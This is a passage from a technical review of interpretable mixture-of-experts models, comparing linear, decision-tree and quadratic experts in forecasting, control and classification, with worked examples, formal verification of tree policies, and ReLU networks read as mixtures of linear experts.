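Other researchers found the same strength in single linear forecasters. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared very simple linear models with five Transformers, including Informer, on nine datasets, some of which IME also used. The simplest model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values, with the same weights for every series in the dataset. Its error for electricity consumption 96 hours ahead was 0.140, compared with 0.193 for the best Transformer. The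 linear models' errors were 20% to 50% lower in most cases, but the two kinds of model had nearly equal errors on one of the oil-temperature datasets.

Zeng and colleagues think the Transformers had looked good because the older methods they were compared with forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in as an input, so errors accumulated. The Transformers forecast all the steps at once, which a linear model can also do. They also suspect that long-range forecasting only works for series with a clear trend and a regular cycle, and a linear formula already captures both. On exchange rates, repeating the last known value beat every Transformer.

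So IME's neural competitors were weak on this kind of data. Later work mostly agrees, with some limits. According to *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023), linear models learn regular cycles well but struggle with signals that have no cycle, or with several series whose cycles differ in length. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) proves that several popular linear forecasters are essentially the same model, and notes that deep networks often improve on them only marginally. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), summarizing the debate, adds that Transformers have an advantage when outside variables matter or when the series depend on one another. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticizes the field for judging models by average error on a few fixed datasets. A lower average there may not mean better forecasting, whether the winning model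 is linear or not.

The cleanest evidence on mixing comes from Ni, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture-of-Linear-Experts for Long-term Time Series Forecasting*. They trained each of three existing forecasters alone and as a mixture of two to six copies. Two are linear apart from some rescaling of the data, and the third adds a small neural network. Mixing lowered the three forecasters' errors in 32, 38 and 33 of 44 settings. The best of these models matched or beat PatchTST, a newer Transformer, in 7 of 28 comparisons without mixing and in 19 with it. The mixtures had more hyperparameters to tune, which may have helped them, but further experiments led Ni and colleagues to attribute the gain to experts that specialize in different times rather than to the extra coefficients.

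To show what the specialization does, Ni and colleagues built an artificial series that follows one wave from Monday to Thursday and a wave of twice the frequency from Friday to Sunday. Given 24 hours of data, a single linear forecaster failed at the change between Thursday and Friday, while a model with two linear experts handled it.

Ni and colleagues' gate is a small neural network that blends the experts' outputs, and its only input is the time at which the model's input begins. Soft mixing usually makes the experts' coefficients misleading, but it doesn't here because the weights depend only on that starting time. For any given starting time, a mixture of purely linear experts is a single linear formula whose coefficients are weighted averages of the experts' coefficients. Ni and colleagues aimed for accuracy and don't present the model as interpretable, but their gate seems easier to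 understand than IME's.

Others have since built different mixtures of linear forecasters. In *LeMoLE* (2024), the experts use different lengths of past data. In *Super-Linear* (2025), they specialize in different frequencies, and a gate combines a few of them for each forecast. Both systems were designed to improve forecasts rather than to give people a model they can read.

### The printed electricity model

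Ismail and colleagues print one complete model, a miniature with two experts that reads three values of electricity consumption. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the readings that the paper labels as one, two and three steps back, and let e₁ and e₂ be the experts' past errors. The gate computes two scores:

s₁ = −0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.90x₃ + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

s₂ = −0.03x₁ + 0.11x₂ + 0.08x₃ + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

If s₁ is larger, Expert 1 makes the forecast; otherwise Expert 2 does:

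f₁ = −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃

f₂ = −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃

If all three readings are 1 and the past errors are zero, the scores are 0.88 and 0.16, so the gate selects Expert 1, which forecasts 0.831. Expert 2 would have forecast 0.819. If all three readings are −1 instead, the scores are −0.88 and −0.16, so the gate selects Expert 2, which forecasts −0.819. Expert 1 would have forecast −0.831.

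The gate distinguishes sharply between these two inputs, but it makes hardly any difference which expert handles them. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

f₁ − f₂ = 0.032x₁ − 0.06x₂ + 0.04x₃

so for readings between −1 and 1 the experts can never differ by more than 0.132, and they only differ that much if the readings zigzag between the two extremes. A single formula with the average of the two sets of coefficients would stay within 0.066 of both experts everywhere in that range. It would have 3 coefficients, where the full model has 16, and say nearly the same thing.

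The rule is practically the same on both sides of the split, so the split is not evidence that the data contain two kinds of situation with different rules, though one would expect it to be. "Expert 1 handled this input because x₃ was high" is still a faithful account of what the model did. A simple precaution is to run the other experts on the same input before interpreting the gate's choice, because the choice explains very little if their answers agree.

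The coefficients on past errors are odd too. The difference between the scores is

s₁ − s₂ = −0.02x₁ − 0.08x₂ + 0.82x₃ + 0.15e₁ − 0.11e₂

which means that a large past error by Expert 1 makes the gate more likely to choose Expert 1. A large past error by Expert 2 likewise favours Expert 2. This is the reverse of the reason for including past errors in the first place. The likely cause is that the experts are so similar that their errors rise and fall together. When two inputs almost always move together, training can give them nearly any pair of coefficients with about the same overall effect, and the individual signs then mean nothing.

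The forecast depends mostly on x₃, which the paper labels as the oldest of the three readings. For hourly consumption, one would expect the latest reading to matter most, so the labels may be reversed, but the formula alone isn't enough to tell.

This example alone is not a fair test of IME, because the models in the forecasting comparison have ten experts and use far more data. Ismail and colleagues say that their explanations may be harder to understand than those of a single interpretable model, because the reader has to follow the gate's choice before the expert's formula. In this small example, that extra effort brings almost no benefit.

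### Shorter experts

Folino, Pontieri and Sabatino (2024), in *Effective and Interpretable Outcome Prediction by Training Sparse Mixtures of Linear Experts*, built on IME and tried to make the experts use fewer inputs. Their model uses the events so far in an unfinished process to predict how it will end, for example whether a sepsis patient will leave hospital with the most common type of discharge. The gate and the six experts are all logistic regressions, and as in IME, training freezes the experts partway and then refines the gate. They add a last step that deletes the least important inputs from the gate and each expert separately, until each uses no more than a chosen number.

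Folino and colleagues tested the method on seven prediction tasks from two sets of hospital records. Before the deletion step, the mixture had a lower AUC than a single logistic regression on five of the seven tasks. After deletion left each component with at most eight inputs, the mixture had a higher AUC on six. They conclude that several local regressions usually predict better than one. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the single regression kept all its inputs. Deleting inputs can improve a model by itself, since a regression with many inputs tends to fit chance patterns in the training data. They report no result for a single regression with inputs deleted in the same way.

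The six experts printed for one of the sepsis tasks are about as easy to read as a mixture's experts can be. Each uses four inputs, and together they use 20 of the 86 available. One expert raises the probability of an ordinary discharge if the patient has had intravenous fluids. But at this size the mixture has an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for a single logistic regression that uses every input. The mixture scores higher than the regression, at 0.72, only when each expert may use six inputs.

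Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, combine decision trees, linear classifiers and classifiers with curved (quadratic) boundaries under one linear gate. They mix the types because a straight boundary may suit one region of the data and a set of yes-or-no tests another, so a tree doesn't have to grow large to imitate a slanted line. They report accuracy competitive with a mixture of trees alone and with random forests, which average many trees. Ismail and colleagues had already combined linear and soft-tree experts on the store-sales data, with an error of 565, slightly worse than the 548 for soft trees alone.

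These papers extend IME's design, but none of them reruns its store-sales comparison, and no independent repetition of that experiment seems to exist.

### Linear controllers for simulated robots

Control is harder than forecasting because each action changes the situation the controller faces next. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) used linear experts to control six simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a two-jointed arm. At each moment, a linear gate scores eight experts based on the body's current state, such as its joint angles and speeds. The expert with the highest score then sets the force at every joint, using one linear formula per joint.

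The controller learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward, for example by moving it forward without falling. Vincze and colleagues used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which also rewards some randomness so that the controller keeps exploring. A neural network, the critic, estimates how good each action is. It is used only in training, so the finished controller consists entirely of linear experts and a linear gate. Two extra penalties push the gate to use the experts equally, which is a stricter requirement than IME's.

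For comparison, Vincze and colleagues trained neural networks of three sizes with the same algorithm. The small networks have about as many parameters as SMoSE uses for one decision, the medium ones about as many as it has in total, and the large ones about 70,000 or more. The scores below are average total rewards, so higher is better. The arm's scores are negative because it only receives penalties. The last column gives the best score among interpretable controllers from earlier papers.

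| Task | SMoSE | Small network | Medium network | Large network | Best interpretable rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,021 | 4,358 | 1,090 |
| One-legged hopper | 2,816 | 3,076 | 3,224 | 2,636 | 2,005 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,245 | 4,163 | 4,894 | 5,255 | 2,211 |
| "Cheetah" | 7,310 | 7,214 | 8,992 | 11,810 | 6,389 |
| Arm | −5.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −58.5 |
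| Swimmer | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 | 280 |

SMoSE beat the earlier interpretable controllers on five of the six tasks. The size of its lead is less certain because Vincze and colleagues estimated many of the other controllers' scores from published graphs. One controller also has identical scores on two tasks, which is probably a copying error. Small neural networks, with 108 to 720 parameters, beat SMoSE on four of the six tasks, and medium networks beat it on five. On the cheetah task, the large network scored about 60% more than SMoSE.

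On the swimmer, the rivals that scored about 280 were short programs found by an evolutionary search, and they did far better than every neural network in the study. All the controllers trained with soft actor-critic did poorly, so the training method is a more likely cause of SMoSE's low score than the linear experts are.

Vincze and colleagues tried between 3 and 32 experts but report no result for a single linear controller, so, as with IME, it is unclear how much of the performance comes from mixing. Three experts reached 93% of the eight-expert score on the walker, 87% on the cheetah and 84% on the hopper. Using 32 experts raised the cheetah's score to 7,970, still below the medium network's. The team chose eight to balance performance against the effort of interpretation. No independent group appears to have repeated the study.

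Vincze and colleagues also examined the learned controllers expert by expert. The simplest to follow is the controller for an arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target, because its experts rely mainly on the target's position and its distance from the fingertip. Even so, it is often unclear what an expert is for. The paper describes Expert 4 as moving away from the target, and suggests that Expert 3 does so to build up momentum for the experts that act after it. These are reasonable guesses, but the formulas don't confirm them. A formula gives the force at a joint, and the same force at the shoulder moves the fingertip left if the arm points up and right if it points down, so one has to watch the arm move to find out what an expert accomplishes.

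To make the gate easier to interpret, Vincze and colleagues fitted a small decision tree for each expert that predicts whether the gate will select it. These trees are post hoc explanations and only approximate the gate. Because each tree predicts separately, two trees can predict that their experts will be selected for the same state, or none may.

They also describe the gate directly, with scores that leave out the small coefficients. If y is the target's height and d is how far the fingertip is above the target, the scores for two of the experts are

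s₇ = −2.5y + 6.4d

s₈ = −2.6y + 10.3d

The simplified gate scores contradict the paper's explanation that the gate selects Expert 7 when the target is low and the fingertip is well above it. Expert 8 scores higher than Expert 7 whenever y is negative and d is positive. For y = −0.1 and d = 0.1, for example, Expert 8 scores 1.29 and Expert 7 scores 0.89. Expert 7 never has the highest simplified score of the eight experts. The actual controller probably does use Expert 7, since training penalizes idle experts. If so, the small coefficients that the description omits must determine when.

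## Decision-tree experts

Vincze and colleagues used small decision trees to describe a linear gate after training. In a mixture of tree experts, the trees instead make the predictions, and a linear gate selects among the trees. This combination makes sense because trees and linear gates handle different kinds of boundary well.

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so each leaf covers a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. If the true boundary between two answers is diagonal, the tree has to approximate it with a staircase, and each step takes more tests. A linear gate combines all the inputs, so it can make a diagonal boundary with one cut. But a tree can pick out a middle range, such as body temperatures between 36 and 38 degrees, with two tests, while a single straight cut can't because the range has two edges.

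*MoËT* (Mixture of Expert Trees; Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the diagonal case with an agent that has to leave a square grid. The agent's best move is left if it is below the diagonal and right if it is above. A single tree needs 9 nodes (tests and leaves) to express this on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. A mixture of two experts needs three nodes at every size, counting the gate as one. On the 5 × 5 grid, the gate compares 1.06x + 1.11y with 4, where x and y are the agent's column and row, counted from zero. At column 1, row 2, the sum is 3.28, so the agent goes left. At column 3, row 2, it is 5.40, so the agent goes right. Each expert in this mixture is a tree with no tests and one fixed answer, so the gate alone determines the move.

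### How to train a mixture of decision trees

Gradient descent can't train ordinary trees. Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a version of EM instead. Their method, MoDT, starts with random gate coefficients and repeats five steps:

1. For each training example, the gate computes a score sⱼ for every expert, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. It turns the scores into weights gⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).
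2. An ordinary tree-building procedure fits one tree per expert. Each tree uses all the examples, but an example counts in proportion to gⱼ.
3. For each example, the method records the probability cⱼ that tree j gives to the correct answer. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues call this the tree's confidence.
4. It computes hⱼ = gⱼcⱼ / Σₖ gₖcₖ, the probability that expert j is responsible for the example.
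5. A linear regression predicts the differences hⱼ − gⱼ from the inputs. The method multiplies the regression's coefficients by a learning rate γ and adds them to the gate's coefficients.

The weights in step 2 affect where a tree splits. Tree-building procedures usually choose the split that most reduces impurity, for example the Gini index 1 − Σ p², where each p is one class's share at a node. Suppose two examples of class A and two of class B reach a node. Unweighted, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the impurity is 0.5. If each A has weight 0.9 and each B 0.1, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1 and the impurity drops to 0.18. This tree then gains little from separating the classes, and another expert can classify the B's. Vasic and colleagues also weight the examples, but by hⱼ instead of gⱼ.

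Brüggenjürgen and colleagues work through steps 3 and 4 for one example and three experts. The gate's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trees assign probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer. The products are 0.70, 0.18 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, 0.93, gives 0.753, 0.194 and 0.054. The first expert's share rises because its tree assigned the highest probability to the correct answer, while the third's falls by almost half.

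The regression in step 5 updates the gate toward these values. For this example, it is fitted to differences of +0.053, −0.006 and −0.046. If it matched them exactly and γ were 1, the new weights would be about 0.715, 0.193 and 0.093, a little more than a quarter of the way to the target values. The regression usually can't match every example, because one set of coefficients has to fit them all.

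Fitting the gate by regression is faster than refitting it as a classifier, because a direct formula gives the regression's solution, while the classifier takes many small steps. Chatterjee and colleagues later proved that with γ below 2, the regression update never makes the gate fit the current hⱼ worse. The trees have no such guarantee, because the usual procedure for growing them picks one split at a time without looking ahead.

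As in IME, training blends the experts but prediction uses hard routing. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend two to five experts with trees of depth two. Such a tree has at most seven nodes, which they compare with an estimate from psychology that people can keep about seven items in mind.

They also offer a gate that uses only two of the inputs. The user can choose the two or let the software choose them by a measure of importance. The gate's regions can then be shown on a two-dimensional plot with straight borders, next to drawings of the trees. With three experts, the two-input gate has 9 coefficients, while a gate that uses all 27 inputs of a steel-defects dataset has 84.

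### MoDT against single trees and forests

Brüggenjürgen and colleagues compared mixtures of three trees of depth two with single trees and random forests on eight public datasets. The table gives the share of test examples each model classified correctly.

| Task | MoDT, two-input gate | MoDT, full gate | One tree, depth 4 | Forest of 3 trees, depth 2 | Forest of 100 trees, any depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
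| Age group of abalones | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Forged banknotes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Quality of cars | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Contraceptive method | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Iris species | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Steel defects | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Exam performance | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

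Both kinds of MoDT beat the single tree on six of the eight datasets and the small forest on almost all of them, but their average lead over the single tree is small. Across the datasets, the two-input gate averages 76.0%, the full gate 76.6%, the single tree 74.8% and the large forest 79.5%.

The gain over the single tree is largest on the steel data. A tree of depth two has four leaves, so it can predict at most four of the seven kinds of defect. Three such trees have twelve leaves. On the training data, Brüggenjürgen and colleagues needed a single tree of 39 nodes to match the 68% accuracy of a mixture with at most 21 nodes. That count leaves out the gate, but here the gate can be shown in one plot of plate thickness against another measurement.

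Restricting the gate to two inputs reduces accuracy only slightly on average, but on the car data accuracy falls by ten percentage points. All six inputs in that dataset are categories, which the software converts to 21 yes-or-no columns. Two such columns can distinguish at most four groups of cars, so the gate has very little information.

The two-input gate did better than the full gate on contraceptive method and exam performance. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues suggest that a simpler gate may avoid fitting chance patterns, or that the full gate may have needed more rounds of training. The second explanation fits better, because the full gate also had lower accuracy on the training data (0.57 against 0.59 for contraceptive method, and 0.53 against 0.58 for exam performance), even though it would be equivalent to the simpler gate if its other coefficients were zero.

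Tuning gave MoDT an advantage in this comparison. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tried 500 combinations of settings for it on each dataset and kept the ten best, but ran the single trees and forests on the software's defaults. When Chatterjee and colleagues ran MoDT with fixed settings and the same tree depth, it scored 0.92 on breast cancer and 0.93 on irises, within 0.01 of the default single tree's scores in the table. The two studies split the data differently, so this isn't conclusive, but the tuning could easily account for MoDT's leads of one or two points.

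### Copying a neural network into trees

Vasic and colleagues had a different reason to use trees. They wanted controllers whose safety a computer can prove, and they cared less about whether a person could read them. Their starting point was VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced to turn a neural network's policy into a single tree. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as pushing a cart left or right given its position and speed. VIPER works as follows:

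1. Let the trained network control the system, and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the network's action from the state.
3. Let the tree control the system. Record the states it reaches and the action the network would have taken in each.
4. Add these records to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step matters because an imperfect tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visits, and the tree has to learn to recover from them.

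When VIPER fits the tree, it also estimates the total future reward after the best and worst actions in each state, and samples the state in proportion to the difference. If all actions in a state are about equally good, a mistake there hardly matters and the tree doesn't need to use nodes on it. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly from positions and speeds instead of pixels, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

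Vasic and colleagues kept VIPER's procedure but replaced the single tree with a mixture. They tested both on five tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), rocking a car out of a valley (Mountain Car), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and Pong. To make the comparison fair, they first increased the depth of the single trees until they stopped improving, at depth 8 on CartPole and depth 30 on Pong.

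The mixtures gained most on Lunar Lander, where the best hard-routed mixture earned a reward of over 260, compared with about 215 for the best single tree. They also beat the single trees on Acrobot. On Mountain Car the mixtures mostly did better, though some single trees were competitive. On CartPole and Pong, both methods reached the maximum reward, and the mixtures copied the network's actions slightly more often (over 99% of the time on CartPole, compared with 97%).

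Vasic and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for the mixtures and picked the best results, which could have inflated the mixtures' scores. When they ran the selected models again, the mixtures stayed ahead in most cases. The single trees may also have been weaker than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Both methods copy a network, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that they do poorly when a tree can't approximate that network well.

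The best CartPole mixture is very short. It pushes the cart right whenever

2.18p + 7.22v + 20.64a + 25.33w > −1

and left otherwise, where p and v are the cart's position and velocity, and a and w are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The best single tree had depth 6. But, as on the grid, both experts are trees without any tests, so this is a single linear rule and the success is no evidence for mixing trees.

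On the harder tasks, the mixtures could grow far too large for a person to read. The search allowed eight experts of depth 20 on Lunar Lander and 32 experts of depth 29 on Pong. Vasic and colleagues say a person can easily simulate a small model, such as one with few inputs and trees of depth ten or less. A full tree of depth ten has 2,047 nodes, so their idea of a small model differs greatly from that of Brüggenjürgen and colleagues. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* notes that VIPER's deep trees are also too large for a person to work through.

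### Proving that a controller is safe

Formal verification means proving that a system has a certain property for every input in some range, which testing can't do.

For CartPole, Vasic and colleagues reused a property from Bastani and colleagues. If the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all start between −0.05 and 0.05, the pole must stay within a given angle of upright. The proof uses formulas for the range of starting states, the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state, and the policy. It adds a formula for the pole tilting too far at some step, and a solver then checks whether any values satisfy all the formulas together. Any such values describe a failure, and if there are none, the policy is safe under those assumptions. Both teams used Z3, a common solver.

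A tree is easy to write as formulas, since each path is a list of inequalities and an action. The gate is harder because its weights contain exponentials, which solvers like Z3 handle badly. Hard routing, though, uses only the expert with the largest weight. This is also the expert with the largest score, because the exponential function is increasing and the denominator is the same for every expert. The solver therefore only has to compare the scores, which are weighted sums. This doesn't work for soft mixing, where the action depends on the actual weights.

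All the CartPole mixtures that Vasic and colleagues checked passed verification. The proofs took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds for two experts and up to 336 seconds for eight. The number of experts affected the time more than tree depth did. They did not check any mixtures for the other four tasks.

Neural networks are usually much harder to verify than decision trees. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that exact methods can need an exponential number of checks in the worst case. Bastani and colleagues compared how long it took to compute, for a tree and a network on Pong, how far a state could change before the chosen action changed. Each of five states took just under 2.9 seconds for the tree. For the network, four states took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour.

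Bastani and colleagues also used Z3 to find a failure that testing had missed. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Because the tree was readable, they could trace the failure to a region where it chose a bad action, and they added one test at the top of the tree to override that action. Z3 then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

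The CartPole proofs are much weaker. They cover only the first 10 of 200 steps, and they replace the real physics with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extended the check for single trees towards the full 200 steps. They selected six tree policies with near-maximal average rewards, three of them made with VIPER. All six passed for 10 steps, but none passed for 200, and one could be verified for only 27. A policy that fails the check may still be safe, because the method slightly overestimates the set of states the system can reach. But two of the VIPER trees also failed before step 200 in actual games. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the failure.

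König and colleagues did not test any mixtures, but Vasic and colleagues' mixtures passed the same kind of 10-step check. The proofs for these mixtures don't cover later steps, so how they behave after step 10 is just as uncertain.

Extending the check may also be harder for mixtures. The method of König and colleagues starts with a box containing all the starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's splits, so that each piece has one action, then computes where each piece goes and repeats. Because a tree's splits are parallel to the axes, the pieces are always smaller boxes. A diagonal gate would produce pieces that aren't boxes, so the verifier would have to either enclose them in larger shapes, which adds error at every step, or track more complicated shapes. The diagonal boundary that makes a mixture compact may therefore make long proofs harder. Even with single trees, most runs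 on CartPole produced so many pieces that the computer ran out of memory.

### Trees alongside other classifiers

Chatterjee and colleagues extended MoDT to a mixture of trees, linear classifiers and quadratic classifiers. The linear experts are support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and the quadratic experts are quadratic discriminants. Chatterjee and colleagues tested the mixture on eight artificial and eight real datasets, with ten random splits and the same training settings throughout. The table gives the accuracies on the real data for trees of depth two and three.

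| Dataset | Forest | MoDT (depth 2 / 3) | Mixed experts (depth 2 / 3) | Most-used expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris species | 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.93 | Tree, 62% |
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.92 | Tree, 53% |
| Actions in a control task | 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.94 | Tree, 100% |
| Income | 0.789 | 0.783 / 0.849 | 0.850 / 0.838 | Linear, 90% |
| Wine | 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | Quadratic, 50% |
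| Votes in Congress | 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.95 | Quadratic, 50% |
| Sonar signals | 0.80 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.73 | Quadratic, 67% |
| Rice varieties | 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.92 | Tree, 42% |

Most of the differences between MoDT and the mixed experts are 0.01 or 0.02, which is within the usual variation between splits. The one large gain, on income, disappears when MoDT's trees have a third level. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that mixing types of expert doesn't always help.

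The gains on the artificial data are clearer, but they mostly come from cases where the gate hardly mixes the experts. Accuracy rose from about 0.64 to 0.69 on four classes shaped like tilted, stretched clouds, and from 0.89 to 0.92 on six classes arranged in sectors. In both cases the quadratic expert handled every example.

The reporting rule also favours the new method when one expert handles more than 90% of the examples. Chatterjee and colleagues then train that type of expert alone as well, and report the higher of the two accuracies. Some of the scores credited to the mixture, including the one for income, may therefore come from a single classifier. This is useful to know for someone who wants a readable model, because a single classifier needs no gate.

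Chatterjee and colleagues present the gate's choices as a guide to the structure of the data, but one of their artificial datasets supports this only weakly. Its true boundary is two straight lines that meet at a kink, yet the gate assigns one line to the linear expert and the other to the quadratic expert. The choice of a quadratic expert for a region therefore doesn't prove that the boundary there is curved.

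Whether a quadratic discriminant is readable depends on the number of inputs. It describes each class c as a bell-shaped cloud of points and scores a new point x by

log π_c − ½ log|Σ_c| − ½(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

where π_c is the share of examples in the class, μ_c is the centre of the cloud, and Σ_c is a table of how much each input varies and how each pair of inputs varies together. The class with the highest score wins.

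With one input, the resulting rule can be very simple. Suppose two equally common classes are both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The discriminant assigns values between −1.57 and 1.57 to the narrow class and all other values to the wide class. With two inputs, a person can still plot the classes. With more, the formula multiplies pairs of inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others and no single coefficient describes it.

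The number of parameters also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With p inputs, each class needs p parameters for its centre and p(p + 1)/2 for its spread. The total is 14 per class for the four iris measurements, but 1,890 per class for the 60 sonar inputs, or 3,780 for the two classes. The sonar training set has only 156 recordings, so many of these parameters must be poorly determined too. By contrast, a tree of depth two has three tests and four answers however many inputs there are.

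Chatterjee and colleagues' mixture is harder to read than MoDT, even when every expert is simple, because it predicts by soft mixing. They describe their evidence of interpretability as structural, and they did not test whether people understand the model.

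## The gate: where the complexity can go

A system could recognise handwritten digits with ten experts, where one outputs "0" for every image, another always outputs "1", and so on up to "9". The gate is a large neural network that picks one expert for each image. These experts are very easy to understand, and because the routing is hard, the chosen expert's rule faithfully describes the final step. But the system as a whole is an opaque digit classifier. If it reads a smudged 7 as a 1, the only explanation available is that the gate picked the expert that always outputs "1".

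Someone who has read all k experts of a hard-routed mixture can work out the candidate answers f₁(x), …, f_k(x) for any input x. The prediction will be one of these, but reading the experts doesn't reveal how the gate selects it. How much this matters depends on how far apart the candidates are. In the small electricity model that Ismail and colleagues printed, the two experts give almost the same answer, so even an unreadable gate would leave little doubt about the prediction. The ten digit experts never give the same answer, so the gate alone determines which digit is predicted.

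### ReLU networks as mixtures of linear experts

Many ordinary neural networks are already hard mixtures of linear experts, yet people don't find them transparent. These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). As long as no unit switches on or off, every step is linear, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula.

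The smallest example is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), a network with two hidden units. When x is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is x. When x is negative, only the second unit is on and the output is −x. This is the absolute value function again, with the same two linear experts and the same hard switch.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derived the formula for any number of layers. With two hidden layers the network computes

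y = w₂D₂(W₁D₁(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂

where W₀, W₁ and w₂ hold the learned weights and b₀, b₁ and b₂ the constants. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For a fixed pattern of units, the coefficients on x are w₂D₂W₁D₁W₀. The inputs that produce one pattern form a region with flat sides, and no two regions overlap. Each region therefore has its own linear expert, and the gate is whatever determines the pattern.

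Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved a more general result. They treat a network as a spline, a function assembled from simple pieces:

y = Σᵣ 1(x ∈ ωᵣ)(αᵣ·x + βᵣ)

Here 1(x ∈ ωᵣ) equals one if x lies in region r and zero otherwise, so the formula describes a mixture of linear experts with hard routing. The theorem covers the standard convolutional and residual networks for images if their activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the explicit formula to networks that process graphs.

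The number of regions grows quickly. Sudjianto and colleagues built a toy network by hand, with two inputs between −1 and 1, two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The first-layer units switch along the two diagonals of the input square, dividing it into four triangles.

- In the top triangle both first-layer units are on. The second-layer units switch along four lines that all cross one another, which makes 11 regions.
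- In the left and right triangles only one first-layer unit is on. The four switching lines are parallel, which makes 5 regions in each triangle.
- In the bottom triangle both first-layer units are off, so nothing varies and there is 1 region.

Six units thus produce 22 regions. If the output adds up the second-layer units, the formula at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0 is −1.06x₁ + 1.06x₂ − 0.6. Raising x₂ to 0.3 switches on one more unit, and the formula becomes −1.30x₁ + 1.30x₂ − 0.9.

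For trained networks, Sudjianto and colleagues counted only the regions that contain training examples. They also tried to simplify the networks by merging neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fitting one new formula to each merged group. The counts before merging come from one network per dataset, and the last three columns are averages over 100 runs.

| Dataset and measure | Training examples | Formulas in the network | Formulas after merging | Network's score | Merged model's score |
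| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated wave (error) | 1,600 | 64 | 10.3 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| House prices (error) | about 400 | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| Simulated circles (AUC) | 1,600 | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Credit records (AUC) | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

On the credit records, the network used nearly as many formulas as it had training examples. About 98% of its regions held either a single example or only examples with the same outcome, so the formulas for those regions don't show what matters in general. A single logistic regression was usually enough to match the network, so most of the gate's complexity was unnecessary. But on the circles, merging lowered AUC by 0.045.

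*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that the average number of patterns in an untrained network is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. The wave has one input, so 160 units give a bound of about 160, and the trained network had 64 regions containing data. The credit data has 35 inputs, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

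In these networks, the gate also seems to hold most of what is learned. According to *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), the on/off states of the units hold almost all the information that a ReLU network learns. So the networks that people call black boxes can have simple experts, and they are hard to read because of the number of experts and the rule that selects among them.

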